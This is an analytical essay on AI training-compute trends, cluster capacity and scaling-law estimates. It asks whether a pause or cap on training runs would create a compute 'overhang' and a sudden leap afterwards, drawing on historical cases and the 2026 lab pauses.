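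Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, developers had typically spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on later training, until new reasoning methods let them cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could now need only $20 million of pretraining, with later training unchanged.

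OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments, more problems to train on and more time, and its competitors were catching up. Epoch AI therefore expected the decline to be temporary. Once later training also became expensive, developers would have to increase total compute again, and by then they would own far more chips. Erdil had also predicted a return to larger models, giving an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

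### The return to larger pretraining

The best evidence of a return comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining results in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He used log-perplexity, another name for loss, measured on text the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability a model gives the correct next token rises from about 40% to 47%.

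As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the chart shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception. Loss then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, so better methods contributed along with larger runs.

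This looks like a neglected metric resuming quickly, but the measurements have weaknesses. The models were tested on OpenAI's own code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so the results may not represent other kinds of text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may have affected the scores. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Two models from before the plateau are also too few to establish an old trend, so we can't tell whether loss has returned to it.

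What outsiders know about individual models is much less certain:

- **Gemini 3:** Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, one of Hoffmann's co-authors, credited it in November 2025 to better pretraining as well as better later training. He gave no compute figure.
- **Claude Mythos 5:** *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, an outside analysis, estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and 10 trillion parameters. *My picture of the present in AI* has a similar estimate for an earlier Mythos model, based on how many chips a company could have used for three months. Anthropic has confirmed neither.
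- **GPT-5.5:** The first of these analyses suggests that it may also have used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is doubtful, because its loss is close to that of GPT-4.5. *How to update if pre training is dead* implies that GPT-4.5 used only 3 to 6 × 10²⁶, with older methods.
- **GPT-6 Astra:** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training", reinforcement learning and alignment. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training took 100,000 chips and 90 to 120 days. A figure of 10 trillion parameters, in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, is only a rumour.

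Infobae's figures allow a rough estimate of Astra's compute. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) reports that Nvidia recently trained a model at 1,060 trillion operations a second per chip. At that speed, 100,000 chips would perform between 0.8 and 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 to 120 days. Astra's chips were probably somewhat slower, and part of the time may have gone to reinforcement learning, so its pretraining probably used less compute than this.

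Most open models now use a design called mixture of experts, in which the total number of parameters is large but only some of them work on each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters at a time and trains on 18 trillion tokens. Since compute depends on active parameters, the run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a few hundred times less than the estimate for Astra.

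### How large a run could existing clusters support?

The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra may have used twice as much. The most compute a developer could use for a run without building anything is the number of chips it has multiplied by their speed and the length of the run.

Colossus 2, a US cluster, has 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and 440,000 newer GB300s, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. If all 550,000 chips matched Nvidia's result for 100 days, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A realistic figure is lower, because the GB200s are slower and no one has shown that such a large cluster can run as efficiently as Nvidia's 12,288 chips.

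The table compares this with other possibilities. Where a source measures computing power in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match it), the calculation assumes each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

| Hardware, used for 100 days | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site (700,000 H100-equivalents) | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 5x | 2.4x |
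| Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 6x | 3x |
| Colossus 2 at 70% of Nvidia's speed | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 7x | 3.5x |
| Colossus 2 at Nvidia's full speed | 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 10x | 5x |
| 12 million H100-equivalents | 4.1 × 10²⁸ | 83x | 41x |

The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates that the company used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025. The last row is close to the total for all AI chips running in the world at that time, according to a cautious estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. No company could bring all those chips together for one training run.

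Existing clusters could therefore support a training run about 2.4 to 5 times as large as the estimate for Astra, or five to ten times as large as Grok 4's. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes only 1.4 years. According to Infobae, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to use 400,000 chips, which would take up most of this unused capacity.

The chips are also already in use. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about equally between serving customers and research, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company that put all its compute into one training run would have to turn away customers and stop the experiments that improve its methods.

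### What ten times the compute would buy

Hoffmann's equation can be used to estimate how much extra compute lowers loss. If a developer divides compute, C, optimally between parameters and text, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^−0.154. The exponent's magnitude is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28), where 0.34 and 0.28 are the two exponents in Hoffmann's equation.

| Increase in compute | Fall in removable loss | Years of growth at fivefold a year |
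|---|---|---|
| 3x | 16% | 0.7 |
| 5x | 22% | 1.0 |
| 10x | 30% | 1.4 |
| 40x | 43% | 2.3 |

At 10²⁷ FLOP, the equation predicts that only about 0.08 of removable loss remains, so ten times as much compute would lower the total loss by only about 0.02. Moving from Gopher to Chinchilla lowered it by 0.06 with no extra compute. The constants from the replication attempt give smaller numbers but a similar comparison. Both versions are based on much smaller runs, so neither is reliable at this scale.

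Recent measurements from Magic, a company that develops coding models, also show shrinking gains. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the loss on unseen maths problems falls from 0.890 to 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 as compute rises roughly tenfold each time. The last step reduced the loss by about half as much as the one before. Magic also claims that its methods are more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open models, but outsiders have not confirmed this. If other developers could make a similar gain, it would help them as much as using all the spare capacity in existing clusters.

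GPT-4.5 is a rough guide to what such gains mean for users. It scored ten points higher on the capabilities index than the best non-reasoning model of April 2024. Even if all ten points came from OpenAI's tenfold increase in pretraining, they would equal only about nine months of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured for reasoning models, 14 points a year.

### What slows a larger run

Developers can use spare chips quickly, but adding more takes longer as projects grow. Epoch AI estimated the delay between planning and use at different levels of investment:

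| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

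Each tenfold increase adds about a year of delay. If OpenAI's compute kept growing at its recent pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects these delays to push that back to about 2035. Companies can sometimes build faster. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Developers could also keep increasing training runs fivefold for another year or two by giving them a larger share of existing chips. That would use up the spare capacity, so later growth would depend on construction.

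Developers have little room left to lengthen training runs. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. A developer that trains for too long finishes with outdated methods and chips, and would have done better to start later.

Developers once neglected text as an input, but it may now be a bottleneck. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should learn from about 216 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as Marin's collection contains. Mixture-of-experts models need even more text for each active parameter. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* considers it workable to repeat the same text four or five times, but expects text to run short from 2027. Five passes through a collection the size of Marin's would supply only 90 trillion tokens. Large companies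 probably have more text than Marin, and they can generate more.

The cost of serving large models has become less of an obstacle. A model must fit in the memory of a group of closely linked chips, which must read the active parameters again for each new token. According to the same analysis, Nvidia's 2023 systems could serve models of about 1.3 trillion parameters at a reasonable speed, and its 2025 systems can serve models of about 27 trillion. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI estimates that one GB300 chip has eight times the serving capacity of an H200, which Nvidia introduced in 2024. In a test with one large model, however, the GB300 achieved only about half of what Epoch AI had calculated.

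Chip makers were therefore building up latent capacity for large models while developers were making their models smaller. Price still limits how large a model can usefully be. Erdil estimated in 2024 that a model with 100 trillion parameters might cost $3,000 per million output tokens, which is 20 times the price of GPT-4.5. Few customers would pay that unless the answers were much better.

Very large runs also have faults that are rare in smaller ones. If each chip causes one interruption every 50,000 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips stops every five hours, but one of 550,000 stops every five and a half minutes unless its software can work around the failure. GPT-4.5 needed more chips than OpenAI had in one cluster, so engineers had to change their system to train across several. Lockwood quotes a team member who said the next tenfold increase would require fault tolerance.

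### Could the gain still be sudden?

A small fall in loss can matter more than it seems. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved maths problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki reports that this model then began to produce "groundbreaking results", solving one problem after another. He expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Yudkowsky similarly said of the published chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

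Better methods could also arrive together with more compute. If a developer became ten times as efficient and trained with five times as much compute, the effect would equal a 50-fold increase in compute, and removable loss would fall by about 45%. Pachocki thinks AI systems could discover a wave of improvements to pretraining as early as 2027. Rapid progress would then come mostly from new inventions, not from capacity left unused while developers neglected model size.

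There are good reasons to doubt that lower loss caused the sudden results in maths. As thezvi notes, AI companies were improving many things at once, including reinforcement learning. Progress across many tests was also much steadier than in maths. The capabilities index kept rising at about the same rate until the beginning of September 2026, even though OpenAI's pretraining had sped up by then. But that data ends just before Astra's release, and an average of many tests can hide a leap in one of them.

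The remaining capacity is probably too small for a general leap. Developers seem to have already used much of what they had built up by 2025, in several models released over about a year. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that training compute could still grow 100- to 400-fold, but that this would take until about 2029 to 2031, as companies build and pay for new clusters. With today's clusters, a developer could perhaps use five times Astra's training compute straight away. That might let a model solve a class of problems that earlier models could not, but Hoffmann's equation predicts that it would remove less than a quarter of the remaining avoidable loss.

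## Do these cases support the argument that pausing AI creates an overhang?

The historical cases give only limited support to the argument that pausing AI creates an overhang. Some people who worry about advanced AI still oppose a pause because they expect chips to keep improving while developers wait. They think AI would then leap forward when the pause ended, leaving people no time to get used to the stages in between. The cases suggest the size of any leap would depend mostly on what the pause covered and on who kept buying chips during it.

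### What people mean by "overhang"

"Overhang" has no agreed meaning. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that the writer's friends, when asked, most often defined "hardware overhang" as a situation where enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless because, with good enough methods, even a little hardware would be enough for human-level AI.

An overhang, in the sense associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is spare hardware already available when advanced AI arrives. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagined computers improving for years while nobody could work out the software for human-level intelligence. Once somebody did, the AI could copy itself onto the cheap hardware, and AIs would soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while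 hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI is therefore rare for a time.

An overhang of Bostrom's kind can arise without a pause. Suppose a cluster performs 10²⁷ operations in 100 days to train a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the same cluster could then in theory run more than a million copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second. Chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training one, but even at a tenth of the efficiency the cluster could run over 100,000 copies.

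OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "overhang" in another sense, defining a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, the 95th-percentile user consumed seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. Among monthly users of ChatGPT's paid business version, 14% had never tried its reasoning features. The amount of reasoning used only roughly measures how much people get out of a model, and OpenAI sells the product, but many people clearly use only part of what they pay for.

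In the argument against pausing, the overhang is the gap between the AI that exists during a pause and the AI that developers could quickly build afterwards. A pause could widen this gap while narrowing the one OpenAI describes, because people would have time to catch up with existing models. Reed summarises an interview in which a researcher calls the untapped uses of existing models a "product overhang" and expects society to spend years exploiting them even if all new training stopped.

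### The argument's premises

In his essay for AI Impacts, Heninger imagines a worldwide ban on AI progress that lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware improves throughout, so developers can train with far more compute than before as soon as the ban ends. Safety researchers then have less time to study the most advanced models, and society has less time to adapt to each new level of capability.

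In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that building AGI (artificial general intelligence) sooner would probably make later progress slower, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* applies this argument to regulation, saying that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang. It also argues that time is more valuable for safety once advanced AI is arriving than beforehand.

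For a pause to produce a leap, three things must be true:

1. Chips and other inputs keep growing at close to their usual pace.
2. The restriction ends suddenly, or somebody evades it.
3. Developers can turn the larger inputs into better models almost at once.

Even then, the leap would only take AI to the level it would have reached by that time without the pause. People would lose experience with the intermediate models. The argument therefore also assumes that this experience is worth more than the extra time before more advanced models arrive.

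### Who would keep buying chips?

Heninger doubts that chips would improve as fast during a pause. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips, and the only one for Google's specialised TPUs. Jet engines, by contrast, kept improving during the long stall in the land speed record because they were developed for air forces and airlines, not for record-breaking cars.

Others have added that a pause would reduce spending on chip factories, data centres and research, and that fewer people would enter the field. They point out that chips were scarce even when AI companies were buying all they could get. If manufacturers were cautious about expanding during a boom, they would be more cautious after losing some of their biggest customers.

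The usual reply is that chips have other buyers. Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, and companies would still need chips to run existing models. The shortage may also have happened because factories take a long time to build, or because a dominant supplier had little reason to produce more, in which case weaker demand would matter less. Students are unlikely to change careers because of a short pause. A pause might have to last five years or more, with people expecting an extension, before many stayed away from the field.

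This reply is convincing for a cap on the size of training runs. Most of OpenAI's compute has gone to customers and experiments, not final training runs, so a cap would leave most of its demand for chips in place. A ban that also covered experiments and new products would reduce demand much more, since companies would have less reason to build data centres for models that could not improve.

Construction would not stop immediately in either case. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Many sites companies have started would open during a short pause.

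The link between money and progress may also be looser than Heninger assumes. *Superintelligence 6*, notes and comments from a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes what it calls a quick look at government funding for renewable energy and several measures of progress in the field. Funding rose steeply around 1980 because of the oil crisis, but the measures of progress hardly responded, and some followed nearly straight lines. If progress in chips responded to funding in the same way, a few years of lower investment might do little to slow it.

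### A two-year cap on training runs

Suppose a law limits training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP for two years and then expires. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would otherwise have reached 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, 25 times the limit.

If companies also stop building clusters, they finish the two years with the same number of chips and can gain computing power only by replacing them. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips rises by about 30% a year, so after two years the same money would buy 1.69 times as much (1.3²). That equals only four months of growth at the usual rate, which would leave companies 20 months behind where they would have been without the pause.

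The result is very different if companies keep building clusters for inference. The total computing power of the world's AI chips recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to 2026 reporting on Epoch AI's estimates. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by 21. If developers could use their share of that computing power for training, they would recover nearly everything they had missed.

| What happens to chips during the cap | Largest run afterwards, compared with the cap | Months of growth recovered |
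|---|---|---|
| No new clusters, old chips kept | 1x | 0 |
| No new clusters, chips replaced afterwards at the same cost | 1.7x | 4 |
| Capacity doubles every year | 4x | 10 |
| Capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, but only half is free for training | 10.6x | 18 |
| Capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, and all of it is free | 21x | 23 |
| Complete return to trend | 25x | 24 |

These figures assume that the cap equals the largest run developers could manage when it begins. If their clusters had spare capacity at that point, the first run after the cap would be larger, but the cap would not have created that capacity.

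Training with 25 times as much compute would remove about 39% of the loss that training can still remove, and 1.7 times as much would remove about 8%, according to an equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to smaller models. Even a complete return to trend would not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' method, but society would still have to absorb two years of change within months.

Some estimates of the leap are far larger. One calculation for a three-year pause assumes that chips become 64 times better value, that algorithms improve by the same factor and that companies become willing to spend eight times as much on a single run. Together, these multiply to about 32,000x. The figure for chips assumes three new generations of Nvidia graphics card in three years, each four times as good as the last, but Nvidia has recently taken about two years per generation. At 30% a year, chips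 would become only 2.2 times better value in three years.

If the pause only caps compute, the calculation should not include algorithmic progress. Developers could use better algorithms as soon as they found them, so their models would improve during the pause and those gains would not accumulate until it ended. The remaining factors multiply to about 18x (2.2 × 8), whereas training runs would have grown 125x in three years without the cap.

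A government could avoid the leap by raising the limit in stages. If the limit in the two-year example rose tenfold every year from the end of the second year, training runs would return to their old trend about four years and eight months later. In his essay on overhang for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman recommends that anyone proposing a limit think about how it ends, and suggests either a gradually rising limit or safety audits of training runs.

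### Would the restriction end suddenly?

Heninger argues that governments find it easier to adopt rules than to repeal them. The coalition that won a temporary ban would still exist when the ban was due to expire, and the industry opposing it would probably have lost money and influence. Even when governments lift a ban, they often keep part of it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The following year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some of these have since been relaxed, but the rules remain stricter than before the halt.

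The ban on supersonic flight over the United States fits this pattern too, since the government proposes to replace it with a noise limit. But nobody depended on supersonic airliners in 1973, whereas companies and investors have spent enormous sums on AI and would press hard for a pause to end.

Stein-Perlman thinks a sudden end to a pause is plausible but far from inevitable. The policy might have a fixed expiry date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country made a surprising advance. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, warned in July 2026 that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The same fear could lead them to end a pause before anyone had planned what should follow.

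Developers might also evade the rules by moving abroad or training in secret. Enforcement tends to get harder as computers improve, because more organisations can afford a training run of a given size. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks people dismiss verification too quickly. He lists options including chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched cuts in compute.

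Several proposals made in 2026 try to avoid the sudden end of a pause. Zhao and other researchers signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which according to Fortune (2026) says the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI deliberately and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In a comment in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 mph. The signatories mostly fear that AI will speed up its own development. That could also happen after a pause, if the models available by then were good enough to do much of the research.

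*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes slowing AI so that as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years. It argues that no end date is needed, because the slowdown could continue until superintelligence arrives. But if such an agreement collapsed after ten years, AI would be eight or nine years behind its earlier trend. It could then leap much further than after a two-year cap, unless the agreement had also limited chips.

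Plan A, a proposal described by Rodriguez and Cox, would keep chips from piling up as quickly by limiting compute itself. Countries would trade compute permits, which would hold growth in compute to one doubling a year. A later pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had found a way to make more advanced AI safe. The plan would require much closer supervision than a cap on training runs.

### Could developers use the extra compute at once?

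Developers learn from each generation of models. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the developer completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, though he does not know how much better. New models also bring in revenue, help with research, generate data and attract talented staff. A developer that paused for two years would probably get less out of the same chips than one that kept going.

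New hardware takes time to master as well. A comment in *Superintelligence 6* quotes Mark Cerny, the lead architect of the PlayStation 4, who said that people had spent eight years learning the previous console's processor in depth. A cap on training would still let engineers build up much of this knowledge by using each new generation of chips for inference, but a ban on AI work would not.

These delays determine how much time people would have between one level of AI and the next. Suppose that after the two-year cap a developer has 25 times as much compute, but makes one intermediate run before the largest. At about 100 days each, the two runs take roughly seven months. The most advanced model then arrives 31 months after the cap began, seven months later than it would have without the cap. But people have only those seven months to deal with advances that would otherwise have been spread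 over 24.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on what safety work is needed. The cap gives two uninterrupted years for research that can make progress with existing models, and for writing laws and building institutions. But researchers lose 17 valuable months if they can learn what they need only from models close to the dangerous level. The cap would help most if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived within those two years.

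The tradeoff looks better if clusters stop growing during the pause. The same developer then restarts with 1.7 times its old compute and needs another 20 months of ordinary growth to reach the level it would have reached without the pause. The pause therefore delays AI by nearly its full length, and people still see most of the intermediate models at the usual pace.

### Is it safer to keep going?

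Some people have concluded from the overhang argument that AI should advance as fast as possible, so that the best models always need most of the available hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this. It argues that an AI using a large share of the world's computers might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon led to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, thinking thousands of times faster than people. A modern data centre needs as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could have room to become much more efficient.

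Another objection on the page is that once developers finish training a model, they can use the same hardware to run many copies of it. Both objections concern spare hardware in Bostrom's sense. They show that racing ahead doesn't protect against an overhang, though they don't show that a pause would avoid catch-up growth.

Altman later expanded OpenAI's computing hardware dramatically, and *If Anyone Builds It* takes this as proof that his concern about overhang was only an excuse. The expansion is hard to reconcile with his argument, since more chips mean more hardware for the first very advanced AI to use. OpenAI could answer that it uses its chips as soon as they arrive, so none sit idle. Either way, his motives don't affect whether the argument is correct.

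In 2014, the reading group raised a more general doubt about Bostrom's version. If hardware is cheap and useful, developers will probably use a great deal of it long before they reach human-level AI, so little should be left over. One participant replied that weaker systems might be unable to use some resources at all, just as a system that cannot read gains nothing from a library. But then the sudden progress would come from learning to read, and we would still need to explain why that happened suddenly.

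Later events have mostly supported the first view. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares the earlier phase of AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because many people already had computers and modems. By the second quarter of 2026, compute had gone from plentiful to scarce, as the paper's title indicates.

### Neural networks and gaming chips in 2012

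In one famous case in AI, the hardware was ready before most researchers used it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. The network had five guesses at each image and missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The team had trained it in five or six days on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games.

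Gamers had paid for the development of these chips while most computer vision researchers preferred other methods to neural networks. Similarly, drivers pursuing the land speed record borrowed an engine that others had developed. But no rule had held AI researchers back. ImageNet, which provided more than a million labelled photographs for training, had also only recently become available, so the chips were not the only new input.

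AlexNet's jump was smaller than its reputation suggests. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet lowered it by another 10.5 points, which would have taken 4.4 years at that rate. Since one year had passed, AlexNet was a little over three years ahead of the trend. Two earlier contests are a weak basis for a trend, but AI Impacts, which included AlexNet among its case studies, also found that it was less than ten years ahead.

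Researchers had been discovering the value of graphics chips for years. In 2007 Nvidia released software that made the chips easier to program for purposes other than graphics. In 2009 a team at Stanford University reported that it could train some networks up to 70 times faster on graphics chips than on an ordinary processor. Dan Cireşan and colleagues then used graphics chips to win several smaller image-recognition contests before AlexNet.

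Using the rest of the capacity took years. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system announced in 2017. Much of that growth came from companies spending more money and connecting more chips, which they could not have done immediately in 2012.

### A warning after GPT-3

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Andy Jones asked in an online post whether AI was already in an overhang. Jones, who later ran the experiments with Hex, argued that large technology companies could afford far bigger models and had not realised what those models could do. He expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger within months.

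Training GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, based on its size and training data, so a run 100 times larger would need about 3.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 67 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, was probably the first model to clearly exceed 100 times GPT-3's compute, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

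The hundredfold increase therefore took about 40 months from Jones's post to the announcement. At fivefold growth a year, it should take 34. Jones was right that much larger models were worth building, and rich companies had a strong reason to build them quickly, but training compute grew at roughly its normal pace. These companies were unrestricted, so they had not spent years building clusters they were forbidden to use for training. A cap could leave developers with more chips than Google or OpenAI had in 2020, but the episode shows that money alone does not produce a sudden jump in training compute.

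### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 after security incidents involving their own models. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and said it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, described a pause of several weeks in riskier training environments.

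These pauses show that a company can stop part of its training and resume it within weeks, with its staff, chips and software still in place, but they were too short to show whether a long pause would create an overhang. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises by only about 6% in two weeks. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or about half a point every two weeks. Successive record-holders usually differ by several points, which would hide any catch-up.

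The pauses were also partial. Competitors kept working, chip makers kept delivering, and neither company stopped all its research. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader halt covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It set no end date, saying it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Even a long halt by OpenAI would be a poor test of a general pause, because the company could learn from competitors that had kept working.

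Another interruption in 2026 affected customers instead of training. Fortune reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that the government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. As Stein-Perlman points out, developers can keep learning how to build stronger models while they cannot release them. A long ban on releases could therefore create a gap between public and private models even if training never slowed.

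### The closest historical case

A cap on training runs would most resemble what happened to American cars after 1975. Fuel economy standards discouraged powerful engines, but manufacturers kept improving engines to save fuel, and much of that work later helped them raise horsepower. AI developers under a cap would similarly work on algorithms, reinforcement learning and inference, and keep buying chips to serve their customers.

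AI would probably recover faster than horsepower did. Carmakers had to redesign their vehicles and wait for buyers to worry less about fuel. An AI developer with enough chips could begin a larger training run on the day the cap ended and finish it within months. It would have to take some of those chips from paying customers, which would limit the run's size but not delay it for ten years.

A ban on AI development would be closer to the ban on supersonic flight over land, which left manufacturers with little reason to develop suitable engines. AI researchers and investors would similarly move elsewhere. Heninger expects money to return fairly quickly after a ban, but skilled people more slowly. Chips would fare better than supersonic engines did, as long as the ban still allowed people to use existing models.
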